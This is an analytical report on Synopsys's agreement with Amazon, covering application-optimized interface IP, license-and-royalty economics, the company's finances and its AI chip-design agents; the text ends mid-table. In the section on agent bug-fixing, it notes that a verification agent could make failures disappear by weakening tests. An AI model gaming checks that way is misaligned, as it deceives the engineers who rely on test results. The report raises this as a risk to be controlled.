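Mistakes in an interface can be expensive. Synopsys (2026) estimates that an advanced AI chip can cost $500 million to $875 million to design and that a typical one needs two to three tape-outs, bringing the total to $1 billion to $2.5 billion before the first chip ships. Synopsys benefits when customers worry about these costs, so its figures may be high. But even if the real costs are a small fraction of these, one extra tape-out to fix an interface could cost more than licensing it.

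### Standards-based and application-optimized blocks

On the August 2026 earnings call, Ghazi described Factory 1, the standards-based business, as "build once, sell many", according to StatementDog's *新思科技 (SNPS) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a Chinese translation. USB blocks are one example, and Synopsys has taken more than $2 billion in orders for them over the years. Its customers are generally content to have the same USB port as everyone else, because they want one that works and gain little from a special one.

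An AI chip is different because its links affect how well it competes. Nvidia can design its processors and the connections between them together. A hyperscaler that licenses a general-purpose link may get one that is slower, is larger or uses more power than necessary. Ghazi said on the May call that such customers need customized IP for their chips to compete with those they could buy. Synopsys is trying to sell them that IP through Factory 2.

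Synopsys (2026) told investors on the day of the Amazon announcement that Factory 2 would deliver "optimized IP subsystems and platforms". In Factory 2, Synopsys shapes the product around one customer's chip. A subsystem is a set of parts, such as a controller, a PHY and some memory, that the supplier has tested together, and it isn't necessarily application-optimized. Synopsys had been selling subsystems for years, and in August Ghazi listed a PCIe 7.0 subsystem for a storage company among the general results of the IP business.

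On the August call, Ghazi described that work more specifically, citing a "need to customize these standards" and to deliver the customized versions sooner. This could mean that Synopsys follows the standard but makes the circuits smaller or more efficient for a particular chip, which can still connect to any compliant product. It could also mean that Synopsys departs from the standard, in which case the chip can connect only to a partner with the same changes.

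How far Amazon can depart from a standard depends mainly on who makes the device at the other end. Amazon controls both ends of a link between two Trainium dies, so it can change almost anything about that link. It has less freedom with links between Trainium chips, since the data may pass through another company's switch. HBM is stricter because the memory maker sets the electrical connections, although Amazon could ask for a controller that suits the order in which its AI models read data. Ethernet leaves the least room because a Nitro card must work with ordinary network equipment.

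### A hypothetical die-to-die link

Suppose Amazon is designing an accelerator with two processor dies that have to exchange about 4 terabytes a second in each direction. All the figures in this hypothetical example are invented except UCIe's lane counts and speeds.

Amazon could use standard blocks, placing eight 64-lane UCIe modules along the edge of each die and running them at 64 gigabits a second. Because the two dies share a long edge with room for more wires, Synopsys instead doubles the number of lanes, halves the speed, and combines the modules into a single block with shared clock and control circuits.

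| | Eight standard UCIe modules | One adapted block |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes each way | 512 | 1,024 |
| Speed per lane | 64 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth each way | 4.1 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s |
| Shape | Eight identical rectangles | A long strip with a gap for the memory interface |
| Energy per bit | 0.5 picojoules | 0.35 picojoules |
| Power at full load | 33 watts | 23 watts |
| Delay | 8 nanoseconds | 5 nanoseconds |
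| Features | Several protocols; start-up checks for an unknown partner | One protocol; one known partner |

The power figures are the energy per bit multiplied by the traffic in both directions, about 65.5 trillion bits a second. A saving of 10 watts is small for one AI chip, which may use 1,000 watts or more. Across a million chips at full load, it would come to 10 megawatts, and Amazon would also save on cooling. The shorter delay helps when one die has to wait for a result from the other.

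Some of the saving comes from removing features. A general-purpose UCIe block has to detect at start-up what the connected die supports, and it may have to support protocols that this chip never uses. Amazon knows which die will be connected, so Synopsys can leave those circuits out. Amazon could also get part of the benefit without customization, because UCIe allows lanes to run at 32 gigabits a second too. It would then need sixteen standard modules, which might or might not fit, depending on the shape of the chip.

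Amazon would be unable to connect another company's die to the adapted block. To add an outside UCIe chiplet later, perhaps for optical connections, it would need a standard block next to the adapted one. The strip also suits only one arrangement of the chip, so a successor with four dies, or with the memory in a different place, could require a new layout even on the same manufacturing process.

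A custom block is also harder to test. Other customers may already have found the faults in a popular standard block, but Amazon would be the first to use this one. Synopsys could reuse some of the circuits and what its engineers had learned, but it couldn't sell the finished block widely, so it would have to recover more of the development cost from Amazon. That is one reason for it to want a royalty as well as a license fee.

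### Synopsys's position in 2026

Synopsys's own sales figures suggest that it is very strong in the newest standards. Ghazi said in August that it had won more than 95% of PCIe 7.0 opportunities in the quarter, after winning more than 90% in the previous quarter, with 18 new licenses. These percentages cover only contracts for which Synopsys competed, by its own count. They exclude companies that design the interface themselves, so Synopsys's share of all PCIe 7.0 chips could be much smaller.

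According to StatementDog, Ghazi also said in August that Synopsys had gained 25 design wins that year for LPDDR6, a type of low-power memory that began in phones and is spreading to other devices. A design win means a customer has chosen the block for a planned chip, but the customer may still cancel the chip or sell very few.

Ghazi said on a call in May that Synopsys had delivered "the industry's first HBM4 IP test chip". A test chip lets engineers measure a block in real silicon, and potential customers would want those measurements before committing to it. "First" presumably means first among companies that license such designs, because AMD launched a processor with HBM4 a few months later and must already have had an interface in development. Synopsys also reported HBM4 progress and memory IP contracts with hyperscalers on the call, but it named no customers.

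The figures for links between dies are harder to reconcile. In May Ghazi gave a lifetime total of more than 150 wins for UCIe. In August he gave a total of more than 100 for die-to-die links, which should be the larger number because that category should include UCIe. Synopsys may have counted licenses the first time and chip designs the second, but it didn't explain the difference. Ghazi said the die-to-die business was on pace to double in a year, which is more informative than either total. Synopsys had also taped out a UCIe block at the standard's top speed of 64 gigabits a second on a 2-nanometer process, so it has recent experience with the type of link that Amazon could customize most freely.

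### Synopsys no longer sells computing cores

GlobalFoundries completed its purchase of Synopsys's processor business on June 2, sooner than Synopsys had expected and almost four months before the Amazon agreement (GlobalFoundries, 2026). Nellis's remark in the Reuters report that Synopsys had moved into computing cores was therefore out of date.

The sale to GlobalFoundries included Synopsys's ARC and ARC-V general-purpose cores, its signal processors, and its neural processing units, which are cores for AI calculations (Synopsys, 2026). It also included ASIP Designer and ASIP Programmer, tools for creating processors suited to one task. Those tools would have been an obvious place to start if Synopsys had wanted to offer Amazon an application-optimized computing core.

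The confusion may come from the $1.75 billion that Reuters gave for annual revenue from chip designs. That figure is for fiscal 2025, when Synopsys still owned the processor business, and the company's results for that year list "embedded processor IP" as part of the segment (Synopsys, 2025). Processors were only a small part of it. Synopsys expected selling the processor business to reduce revenue by about $40 million over the roughly five months left in fiscal 2026. At that rate, the reduction would be a little under $100 million a year, or about 5% of the segment's revenue.

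Besides interfaces, Synopsys kept its logic libraries and embedded memories. Logic libraries contain the small standard circuits from which EDA software builds the digital parts of a chip. Embedded memories hold data on the processor die, and the Amazon agreement may also cover them. Trainium3SR relies on fast built-in memory, so a better memory block could make a chip like it smaller or more efficient. Neither company has said that Synopsys supplied any part of Trainium3SR.

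Synopsys can still help customers build chips that contain cores. For example, it works with Arm on Neoverse Compute Subsystems, which are groups of Arm cores and supporting circuits that customers build into their own chips. Those customers license the cores from Arm. Quartr's *Synopsys (SNPS) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) reports that in March Synopsys also ruled out making complete chips, to avoid competing with its customers. An AI system wrote the summary, so it could contain errors, but it fits what Synopsys has said about Factory 2 and subsystems. There is no evidence that Amazon is licensing computing cores under the agreement, and the sale makes it unlikely.

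### Rival suppliers

Cadence is Synopsys's closest competitor. Tom's Hardware names Cadence and Siemens as rivals to Synopsys in chip design software, but Cadence also licenses PHYs and controllers for PCIe, UCIe, HBM and Ethernet. It bought Rambus's PHY designs in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to buy Arm's Artisan line of logic libraries and memories. Amazon could therefore get most types of standard block from either Cadence or Synopsys. The choice would depend on which had a tested version for the right factory process when Amazon needed it.

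Synopsys has stopped selling processor cores, so it now competes with Arm much less than the Reuters report suggests. Graviton uses Arm's designs and also needs interfaces to memory and other chips, so Amazon can spend more with Synopsys without spending less with Arm. Synopsys helped Arm with the AGI CPU, which Arm launched in March 2026. GlobalFoundries now competes with Arm in cores, although it has aimed the former Synopsys products mainly at cars, robots and industrial equipment.

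| Supplier | Fast interface PHYs | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Yes | Sold in June 2026 |
| Cadence | Yes | Yes, mainly for specialized tasks |
| Arm | Not a main product | Yes |
| GlobalFoundries | Not part of the purchase from Synopsys | Yes |
| Rambus | Sold to Cadence; still offers controllers | No |

Some of Synopsys's strongest rivals supply interfaces as part of the chips they build for customers. Broadcom and Marvell both design fast links and can include them in a hyperscaler's custom chip. Qualcomm gained a similar ability in 2025 by buying Alphawave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections. If Amazon hires companies like these to build more of its chips, it will need fewer blocks from Synopsys.

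Customization would make it harder for Amazon to switch suppliers. With a standard PCIe block, Amazon can seek bids from Cadence and Synopsys before each new chip and switch between them, though it would have to test the new circuits. No other supplier would have a ready replacement for a link that Synopsys had adapted to Trainium. Amazon could limit the problem by customizing only the connections between its own dies, where customization is likely to help most.

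## How the license fee and royalty work

Amazon will pay a license fee for the adapted blocks, plus a royalty that grows with the number of chips it makes. Synopsys has traditionally charged fixed fees for silicon IP, so the new model makes part of its income depend on its customers' production.

### Fixed fees

On Synopsys's May 2026 earnings call, Ghazi described the traditional payment for IP as a "use fee or some level of NRE". A use fee buys the right to put a block in a chip. NRE (non-recurring engineering) is a one-time payment for development or customization. The customer pays for each design, so if Amazon put a Synopsys PCIe block in a new chip, it would owe the same amount whether it made ten thousand chips or two million. It would normally owe another fee to use the block in its next design.

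Fixed fees suit a supplier whose customers start many new chips. Synopsys counts these "chip starts" every quarter, which Ghazi said in August it can do because customers come to it for IP very early in a project (StatementDog). A hyperscaler starts few chips but makes some of them in very large numbers. Amazon probably makes a little over a million Trainium chips a year from a handful of designs. If Amazon doubled production of those chips, Synopsys would earn nothing more from a fixed fee.

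Under the older model, Synopsys instead carries the risk that too few customers will choose a block, because it has to prepare blocks for a new manufacturing process before it knows how many customers will commit. On the May call, an analyst asked when Synopsys would benefit from growing interest in two of Intel's processes, 18A and 14A. Ghazi replied that Synopsys gets paid once a chip designer commits to a process and wants to go into production, not while the designer is still evaluating it. After paying, the customer carries the risk that its own chip sells badly or never reaches production.

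### A hypothetical contract

Under the new model, the customer's total payment is:

License fee + (royalty per chip × chips produced)

Suppose Amazon can license a block for one chip in either of two ways. It can pay a fixed $40 million in use and engineering fees, or a $25 million license fee plus $10 for every chip. These figures are invented because the real terms are undisclosed.

| Chips produced | Fixed fees | License plus royalty | Cost per chip, fixed | Cost per chip, with royalty |
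|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $25 million | – | – |
| 500,000 | $40 million | $30 million | $80 | $60 |
| 1 million | $40 million | $35 million | $40 | $35 |
| 1.5 million | $40 million | $40 million | $27 | $27 |
| 3 million | $40 million | $55 million | $13 | $18 |

The two contracts cost the same at 1.5 million chips, which is the $15 million Synopsys gives up at the start divided by the $10 it earns on each chip. With the royalty, Synopsys gets $35 million if Amazon makes 1 million chips and $55 million if it makes 3 million. The break-even point would rise to 3 million chips at a royalty of $5 a chip and fall to 750,000 at $20.

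This calculation ignores the fact that Amazon would pay the license fee while its engineers were still designing the chip, but royalties only as the factory delivered chips, perhaps years later. If the royalties arrive three years after the fee on average, and Synopsys discounts future payments at 10% a year, a $10 royalty is worth about $7.50 when the companies sign. Amazon would then have to make about 2 million chips before Synopsys came out ahead.

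In real contracts, the supplier may also ask for a minimum royalty, and the customer may ask for a cap or a lower rate at high volumes. If Amazon guaranteed at least $10 million in royalties in this example, Synopsys would get $35 million even if Amazon canceled the chip, so Amazon would carry most of the risk again. With a $30 million cap on royalties, Amazon would pay at most $55 million in total. Synopsys hasn't said whether the real agreement has a minimum or a cap.

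### Who carries the volume risk

With fixed fees, Amazon bears all the risk of making fewer chips than planned. In the example, it owes $40 million even if it cancels the chip. With a royalty, it would owe only $25 million, and Synopsys would receive $15 million less. In exchange, Synopsys earns $10 on every chip beyond the break-even point, with little extra work because it has already finished the block.

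Synopsys has little control over how many chips Amazon makes. A chip can be late because of problems with the physical design, as Trainium2 reportedly was, or because the factory or the memory makers can't supply enough parts. Amazon can also decide to buy more chips from Nvidia or Qualcomm. In each case Synopsys would lose royalties even if its block worked. Contracts with several customers would spread this risk, and Synopsys already has several for application-optimized IP. But many of those customers will probably be building AI hardware, so a fall in AI spending could reduce royalties from many of them at once.

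Even so, a royalty can suit both companies. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Amazon cancels the chip before production, and that otherwise it makes 2 million chips. The royalty contract then costs Amazon $25 million if it cancels and $45 million if it doesn't. The average is $40 million, the same as the fixed fee, but Amazon pays the larger amount only when it has a successful chip to help cover it.

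The companies may also have different forecasts. If Amazon expects to make 1 million chips and Synopsys expects 3 million, each will think the royalty contract is better for itself. Amazon is more likely to be right, since it knows its own plans for data centers and future chips. Synopsys therefore has to be careful when a customer is eager to replace a fixed fee with a royalty, because the customer may expect low volumes.

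A royalty also gives Synopsys a stronger reason to help after it delivers the block. Under a fixed-fee contract, Synopsys might still help in order to win work on Amazon's next chip, but it would lose no money if production started six months late. With a royalty of $10 per chip and planned output of a million chips a year, that delay would postpone $5 million of income, and Synopsys would never receive it if production still ended on the original date.

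### Why Amazon might agree

Amazon makes so many chips that it might expect to pass any break-even point and so pay more under the new model. Ghazi's explanation is that hyperscalers' chip plans depend on Synopsys's IP, which would give Synopsys bargaining power. This argument is weaker for standard blocks, which Cadence also sells, than for a link designed around Trainium. But Amazon can negotiate the price before it commits to such a link.

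Ghazi also acknowledged a limit on what Synopsys can charge. Speaking about its products in general, he said he did not expect customers to "pay 20%, 30% more by just delivering the same". Customization gives Synopsys something new to charge for. Futurum Research similarly expected, in *Synopsys Q2 FY 2026* (2026), an analysis produced partly with AI, that customized IP would lead to larger deals than license fees and limited engineering fees allow, provided customers accept a different way of sharing the value.

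The adapted block has to save Amazon more than it costs. In the earlier hypothetical example of a link between two dies, customization saved 10 watts per chip. A chip running at full load for four years would use about 350 kilowatt-hours less electricity, worth roughly $25 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $10 royalty would take less than half that saving. Amazon would also have to recover any extra license fee and the cost of testing a new design, so customization makes more sense as volumes grow.

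A $10 royalty per chip would hardly affect Amazon's chip business as a whole. On a million chips a year it would come to $10 million, while the business's annual run rate has passed $25 billion. The royalty could matter more for an inexpensive chip such as a Nitro controller than for a large AI processor, so the rate would probably have to differ between chips. Amazon would also pay more if it owed a separate royalty on each of several blocks in the same chip.

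High volumes could eventually give Amazon a reason to replace the licensed block with its own design. If Amazon made 3 million chips a year, a royalty of $10 a chip would come to $30 million annually, enough to pay a sizable team to design a replacement. Under a fixed fee, replacing the block would save Amazon nothing on the current chip. Synopsys therefore has to set the royalty low enough that Amazon would still prefer to license when it plans the next generation.

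### Royalties on chips that Amazon uses itself

Arm's contracts are the best-known precedent for this kind of agreement and have combined license fees with royalties for decades. According to Arm's annual reports, customers generally owe a royalty on every chip, either a percentage of its selling price or a fixed amount per unit. In the year to March 2025, royalties made up about $2.2 billion of Arm's $4.0 billion in revenue.

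Arm's royalties also last a long time. Before its 2023 initial public offering, Arm disclosed that about 46% of its royalty revenue in the previous fiscal year came from products it released between 1990 and 2012. Companies keep making inexpensive chips with old Arm cores, and the software written for those cores gives them a reason to stay with Arm.

Synopsys can't expect its royalties from AI chips to last as long. Trainium4 is due less than two years after Trainium3. Amazon might keep making the older chip after that, but probably not for decades. Synopsys would have to win a place in each new generation to keep the income.

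A percentage royalty is simple when a company sells its chips. If a chip sells for $2,000 and the rate is 1%, the customer owes $20. Amazon mostly puts its chips in its own data centers and rents out computing time, so there is no sale from which to take a percentage. Amazon and Synopsys would have to choose one of these instead:

- A fixed fee per chip. Amazon only has to count the chips, but the fee doesn't rise if a later version is much more valuable, unless the companies set a new rate for each generation.
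- A percentage of an agreed price. The companies could take the price of a comparable chip, or add a normal profit margin to Amazon's costs. They might disagree strongly about either figure.
- A percentage of what Amazon pays the factory. Invoices from TSMC would settle the amount, but manufacturing cost says little about how useful the chip is.
- A share of rental income. This would follow the chip's commercial success most closely, but the hourly price of a server also covers electricity, memory, networking and software.

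Jassy's $50 billion estimate for Amazon's chip business depends on what Amazon would charge itself, which illustrates the problem with an agreed price. Amazon has good reason to choose a high price when describing the business to investors and a low one when calculating a royalty.

The royalty seems most likely to be a fixed fee per chip. Synopsys wrote in its press release that the model should benefit both companies "as production volumes grow", which suggests that the royalty will depend on the number of chips. But the wording could fit a percentage of an agreed price, since that too would bring in more as volumes grew.

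A per-unit royalty needs a careful definition of what counts as a unit. Trainium3 has two processor dies in each package, so a $10 royalty would come to $10 per package if the contract counts packages and $20 if it counts dies. The companies also have to decide whether Amazon pays for chips that fail testing, and whether it owes one royalty or four for a block that appears four times on a die.

Royalty payments would also reveal to Synopsys how many chips Amazon makes, which Amazon doesn't publish. Synopsys sells to Amazon's competitors, so Amazon would want strict limits on who sees the numbers. A fixed fee per chip would at least let Amazon keep its prices and rental income private.

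Outside sales of Trainium3, due to start in 2027, would give some of Amazon's chips a market price. But a buyer may pay for a complete rack, and the companies would then have to work out how much of the price is for the chips. They could use that amount as a reference price for the chips Amazon keeps. They could also set different royalty rates for chips Amazon uses and chips it sells.

### The size of the deal

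The agreement is large for Synopsys's IP business, but how large depends on how many years it lasts. The table divides exactly $1 billion into equal annual amounts for three assumed lengths and compares each amount with the $1.75 billion in IP revenue that Nellis reported for fiscal 2025, which ended in October 2025.

| Assumed length | Average per year | Share of fiscal 2025 IP revenue |
|---|---|---|
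| 3 years | $333 million | 19% |
| 5 years | $200 million | 11% |
| 7 years | $143 million | 8% |

These shares are based on the whole $1 billion being IP revenue, so they are too high if some of it is for design software. If half were for software, a five-year agreement would bring the IP business $100 million a year, or about 6% of its fiscal 2025 revenue. Amazon was already licensing standard blocks from Synopsys, so some of the payments may replace existing business.

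It is also unknown whether the total includes expected royalties. In the hypothetical contract, Synopsys could fairly announce either $25 million, which Amazon has to pay whatever happens, or $45 million, which assumes that Amazon makes 2 million chips. If "$1B+" includes forecast royalties, Synopsys could receive less than $1 billion, but if it covers only guaranteed payments, any royalties would be additional.

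Royalties on Trainium alone would have to be much higher than $10 a chip to make up a large part of the announced value. If they accounted for half of $1 billion over five years, Synopsys would need $100 million a year, or about $100 a chip if Amazon made a million a year. That might be possible for a large AI processor with several adapted blocks, but it is a lot to pay for one interface. Either the royalties cover other chips too, or fixed payments probably make up most of the value.

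Payments are also unlikely to be even from year to year. Synopsys would receive money for licenses and engineering work first, and royalties after the adapted blocks reached production. If Amazon is only now choosing the blocks, the first royalties may be several years away. A short agreement would then bring in few royalties, unless Amazon had to keep paying on chips it made after the agreement ended.

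Synopsys's backlog, the value of contracted work it has not yet delivered, may soon indicate how much Amazon has committed to pay. Glaser said in August that the backlog was $10.9 billion at the end of the third quarter, down slightly from three months earlier because of the sale of the processor business. Companies generally exclude royalties on future production from this figure, so a rise of close to $1 billion by the end of October would suggest that most of the Amazon sum is fixed. This would be weak evidence, because renewals of large software contracts can also move the backlog by hundreds of millions of dollars.

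Synopsys has scheduled its results for December 8 (Synopsys, 2026), and its annual report should follow. The report may describe the new royalty terms in general, even if it doesn't give Amazon's rate.

### Why Synopsys wanted the change

In September 2025, Synopsys reported that third-quarter revenue from its IP business had fallen about 8% from a year earlier, and said the business had performed worse than expected. Ghazi blamed new US export restrictions, which disrupted chip projects in China, and problems at a major foundry customer. He also said that some of Synopsys's own decisions about products and staff had not worked out. The company's shares fell by more than a third the next day.

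Revenue stayed low for two more quarters before it recovered. The table's figures for fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2025 come from Synopsys (2026) and the August call. The other two are estimates based on the growth rate Glaser gave in August and the annual total of $1.75 billion.

| Fiscal quarter | IP revenue, 2025 | IP revenue, 2026 | Change | Adjusted operating margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
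| First | $435 million | $407 million | −6% | 16.3% |
| Second | $482 million | $454 million | −6% | 24.4% |
| Third | About $427 million | $474 million | +11% | 26.5% |
| Fourth | About $405 million | Due December 8 | – | – |

The third quarter of 2026 was slightly better than it looks, because the sale of the processor business a month into the quarter probably cost Synopsys about $16 million in revenue. Without that loss, growth would have been closer to 15%. But growth also looks higher because revenue was so weak a year earlier.

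Ghazi said in May that this recovery came from contracts on existing terms, under the older business model. Glaser added that Synopsys had moved staff to IP for high-performance computing and that more finished blocks would be available to customers later in the year. Royalties from adapted blocks had not had time to contribute.

In May, Ghazi reminded analysts that "a number of quarters ago" he had promised that Synopsys would sign a few customers to a new IP business model by the end of the fiscal year. In August, he said the company was in advanced discussions with several customers about moving from a license plus some non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees to a license plus a royalty. Synopsys announced the Amazon agreement on September 30, a month before the fiscal year ended.

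Elliott Management, an American investment firm known for buying stakes in companies and pushing for changes, was also pressing Synopsys to earn more from its products. Elliott signed a cooperation agreement with Synopsys in May, and Elliott's Jesse Cohn joined the board as an independent director. According to Ghazi, Elliott agreed that Synopsys's products were essential to customers, then asked whether the company could charge more for the value those products provide, become more efficient and raise its profit margin.

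Ghazi said Synopsys had been talking about the same goals for at least three quarters. If so, Elliott did not originate the royalty model, though it may have increased the pressure to meet the deadline. Ghazi was describing Elliott's views while Elliott was taking a board seat, so he had reason to emphasize how much they agreed.

The royalty model addresses both of Elliott's questions. It could raise revenue from each successful chip, and most of the extra money would be profit because Synopsys would already have paid for the engineering. The IP business needs that profit because its adjusted operating margin fell from 31.2% in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 24.4% a year later. In the following quarter it was 26.5%, compared with 45.2% for the software segment.

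On the day of the Amazon announcement, Synopsys told investors that it expected IP revenue to grow by at least 17% a year from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. Glaser had said in August that IP revenue should rise again in the fourth quarter. That would bring the fiscal 2026 total to a little over $1.8 billion, only 3% or 4% more than in 2025. Four years of 17% growth would then raise it to about $3.4 billion.

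If the Amazon agreement brings in $200 million a year, all of it new IP revenue, it would supply about an eighth of the increase. The rest would have to come from other application-optimized customers and from Synopsys's standard blocks. Since royalties take years to build up, license fees would probably have to provide much of the growth in the first half of the period.

Synopsys also aims for a company-wide adjusted operating margin of about 50% in fiscal 2030. It expects total revenue to grow by about 15% a year from $9.715 billion, the midpoint of its fiscal 2026 forecast (Synopsys, 2026). At those rates, IP would make up about a fifth of revenue in 2030. If the IP margin stayed at 26.5%, the software segment would need a margin of about 56% for the company to reach its target, so Synopsys has a strong reason to make IP more profitable.

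### The share price

Synopsys shares were up 2.13% at $423.92 during trading on the day of the Amazon announcement, according to dpa-AFX's *Synopsys, Amazon Sign Custom Silicon IP Deal* (2026). The 10% jump came a day later, after investors saw the company's forecasts.

The share price rise on September 30 is the better guide to how investors valued the Amazon deal, though still a rough one. Synopsys has about 192 million shares, so the 2.13% gain added around $1.7 billion to its market value. Revenue of $1 billion spread over several years could not justify that increase by itself, since Synopsys has to pay engineers and other costs from it. Investors may have valued the agreement as a sign that other hyperscalers would accept similar terms. They may also have bought shares in the hope of good news at the Investor Day.

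The 10% rise in Synopsys's shares added roughly $8 billion to its market value, and the profit forecast could explain much of it. Synopsys expected adjusted earnings of $19.04 to $19.12 a share in fiscal 2027, while analysts had expected $17.81 (CNA, 2026). The midpoint of the company's range was 7% above the analysts' figure, so the shares would have risen by about 7% if investors had kept paying the same multiple of expected earnings.

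At the September 30 price, the planned $1 billion buyback would remove a little over 1% of Synopsys's shares and slightly raise earnings per share. Synopsys also announced the OpenAI partnership and its growth targets for 2030 on the same day. CNA reported that the brokerage Berenberg told clients the event had offered "significantly more than the market expected".

Synopsys's forecasts may include money from Amazon. The midpoint of its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast was $340 million above what analysts expected. If that figure includes a first year of Amazon payments, the deal contributed to the forecast that investors welcomed. Synopsys did not say how much it had included.

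## How Synopsys software and AI agents would speed up Amazon's design work

The agreement gives Amazon's engineers wider use of Synopsys's design software, along with AI agents that operate it. The agents should help most with verification, which means checking that a design behaves as intended, because much of that work is repetitive and software can test the result. Synopsys advertises a speedup of up to 50 times for one verification workflow. Even if Amazon achieved that, a new chip would probably still take more than half as long as it does now, because manufacturing and much of the design work would take just as long.

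### The design flow

A chip goes through six main stages before tape-out.

| Stage | Input | Output | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Targets for speed, power and cost | A plan of the blocks, memories and links | Requirements change, or an early model misses a bottleneck |
| Hardware code | The plan | Code that describes the logic | Teams interpret the plan differently |
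| Verification | The code and the specification | Corrected code and a record of what the tests covered | Engineers have to find the cause of each failed test |
| Synthesis | The corrected code and a library of small circuits | A list of logic gates and their connections | The logic is too slow for the chip's clock |
| Placement and routing | The list of gates | A layout | Wires are too long or too crowded |
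| Signoff | The layout and the factory's rules | A file the factory can accept | A late fault forces changes to an earlier stage |

Suppose Amazon is designing a queue that holds up to eight packets of data waiting to leave a Trainium chip. In the architecture stage, engineers use a rough model of the traffic to choose the queue's size. They then describe the queue in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what a circuit stores at each tick of the chip's clock. A simulator runs thousands of tests on the code.

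Problems often appear late in the design process. At 2 gigahertz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to travel from one storage circuit to the next. If the layout puts the queue too far from the link, the signal arrives late, and engineers have to move the blocks or add another storage circuit between them. The extra circuit delays every packet by one clock tick, so engineers may also have to change the code and repeat the tests. They may not find the problem until signoff, a later step that calculates timing from the exact shapes of the wires at several temperatures and voltages.

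Synopsys has blamed long schedules partly on doing these steps separately. The company said a modern chip takes at least three years, including the architecture work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys' AI-Assisted EDA Tools Aim To Cut GPU Design Costs in Half*.

Verification is also slow because a simulated chip runs far more slowly than a real one. A software simulator might run a large chip at 1,000 clock ticks a second, so one second of work on a 2-gigahertz chip would take 23 days to simulate. Engineers therefore simulate individual blocks in software and use emulators, machines that imitate the chip in hardware, for longer tests. An emulator running at a million ticks a second would need 33 minutes for the same work. AMD writes that Synopsys's ZeBu emulators let engineers run real software for billions of ticks before the first chip arrives.

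Verification agents could save Amazon's own engineers a lot of time. Alchip reportedly did the placement and routing for Trainium3, so agents for that work would mostly help Alchip unless Amazon took the work over.

### How an agent would fix a bug

Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* describes how Synopsys's verification agent deals with a failed test. Here is how the process might work for a fault in the queue, with invented details:

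1. **Read the failure.** The simulator runs 5,000 tests overnight and 40 fail. The agent reads the logs and groups similar errors. In 31 of the failed tests a packet went missing, so the agent treats them as one bug.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** All 31 tests send packets faster than the link can take them. The agent suspects that the queue loses packets when it is full.
3. **Check the signals.** The agent looks at waveforms, which record the value of each signal over time. The packet vanished during a tick when the queue was full, one packet was leaving and another was arriving. One line of code had told the sender there was room, since a place was about to open up. The line that stores packets still treated the queue as full and dropped the new one.
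4. **Edit the code.** The agent changes the second line so that both follow the same rule.
5. **Rerun the simulator.** It repeats the 31 tests, then all 5,000 in case the change has broken something else.
6. **Check coverage.** Coverage is the share of a list of situations that the tests have exercised. The agent finds that no test has tried this situation with the longest packets, so it writes one.
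7. **Hand over to an engineer.** The agent lists the cause, the changed code and the test results in what Synopsys calls a bug fix manifest.

The engineer still has to choose between the agent's fix and a slower one that makes the sender wait whenever the queue is full. The slower fix would pass the same tests but lose a tick each time the queue filled up. The agent's fix needs a memory that can read and write the same place in one tick, which some compact memories can't do. A simple simulation might not show the difference, but an engineer who knows which memory the final chip will use can choose correctly.

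An agent could also make the failures disappear by weakening the tests, so Amazon would want to control which files it can change. Anand Thiruvengadam, who manages these products at Synopsys, told Tom's Hardware that people would still control the crucial approval points. Customers can remove some of the other checks as they gain confidence. But neither Synopsys nor its rivals have described when their agents stop retrying and ask for help, and an agent that keeps pursuing a wrong hypothesis can use a lot of computing time.

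### From DSO.ai to Autopilot

Synopsys's first major AI product for chip design, DSO.ai, uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts its next attempt. DSO.ai varies the settings of the physical design software, such as how tightly it packs the gates, and scores each result on power, performance and area. Twenty settings with five options each would give about 95 trillion combinations. A single run on a large block can take hours, so DSO.ai has to learn which combinations are worth trying.

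DSO.ai came out in 2020 and has since contributed to more than 100 commercial tape-outs. Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* says customers have reported three times the productivity and up to 25% lower power. In 2023 Synopsys added similar products for verification and for testing finished chips. All of them search for better results on a task an engineer has already defined.

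Later products took on more of the engineer's job:

| Product | First announced or shown | What it does | Use by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | 2020 | Searches for better physical design settings | More than 100 tape-outs |
| Synopsys.ai Copilot | November 2023 | Helps engineers use the software through ordinary language | Available to customers |
| AgentEngineer | March 2025 | Plans and carries out long engineering tasks | More than 50 customer engagements, together with Autopilot |
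| Autopilot | September 2026 | Coordinates agents and controls their access to data and tools | Included in the same 50 |
| GPT-Synopsys | September 2026 | An AI model trained to operate Synopsys's tools | In development |

Synopsys built Copilot with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud (Synopsys, 2023). In September 2025, Synopsys reported on the first prototype of AgentEngineer, which was still under development (Synopsys, 2025). By late October, Synopsys said that Nvidia was trying it out for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of individual tests (Synopsys, 2025). A formal tool could try to prove that no sequence of events can cause the queue to lose a packet.

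Synopsys announced Autopilot and seven AgentEngineers on September 28, 2026, two days before the Amazon agreement. Three of the seven handle verification, physical design and analog circuits, which Amazon or its suppliers work on for every chip. Each AgentEngineer pursues a large goal and gives smaller jobs to task agents, which run the ordinary design software. In the queue example, the AgentEngineer might aim to finish verifying the whole block, while a task agent finds the cause of one group of failures.

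Synopsys says customers can also connect their own agents and choose commercial or open-source AI models. This would suit Amazon, since the two companies plan to develop custom agents together. Amazon has already used agents in its work on Trainium4, but it hasn't said whether Synopsys supplied any of them.

Synopsys rates its agents' autonomy on its own scale from L1 to L5, the highest level. Electronics Media's *Synopsys Outlines Vision for Engineering the Future* (2026) reported an L4 demonstration at the company's Converge conference, and by September Synopsys was calling its agents L5. Thiruvengadam said that L5 means carrying out a complex workflow within limits that people set, so an L5 rating doesn't mean that an agent designs a chip alone.

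The agents have a much shorter record than DSO.ai. Synopsys had more than 30 customer engagements in August and more than 50 a month later, but an engagement can be an evaluation. Synopsys planned to make Autopilot and the agents generally available at the end of 2026.

### The performance claims

Synopsys published its largest figures at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026 and added others in September. It has given some baselines but hasn't named the test designs.

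| Claim | Where the figure comes from | Baseline |
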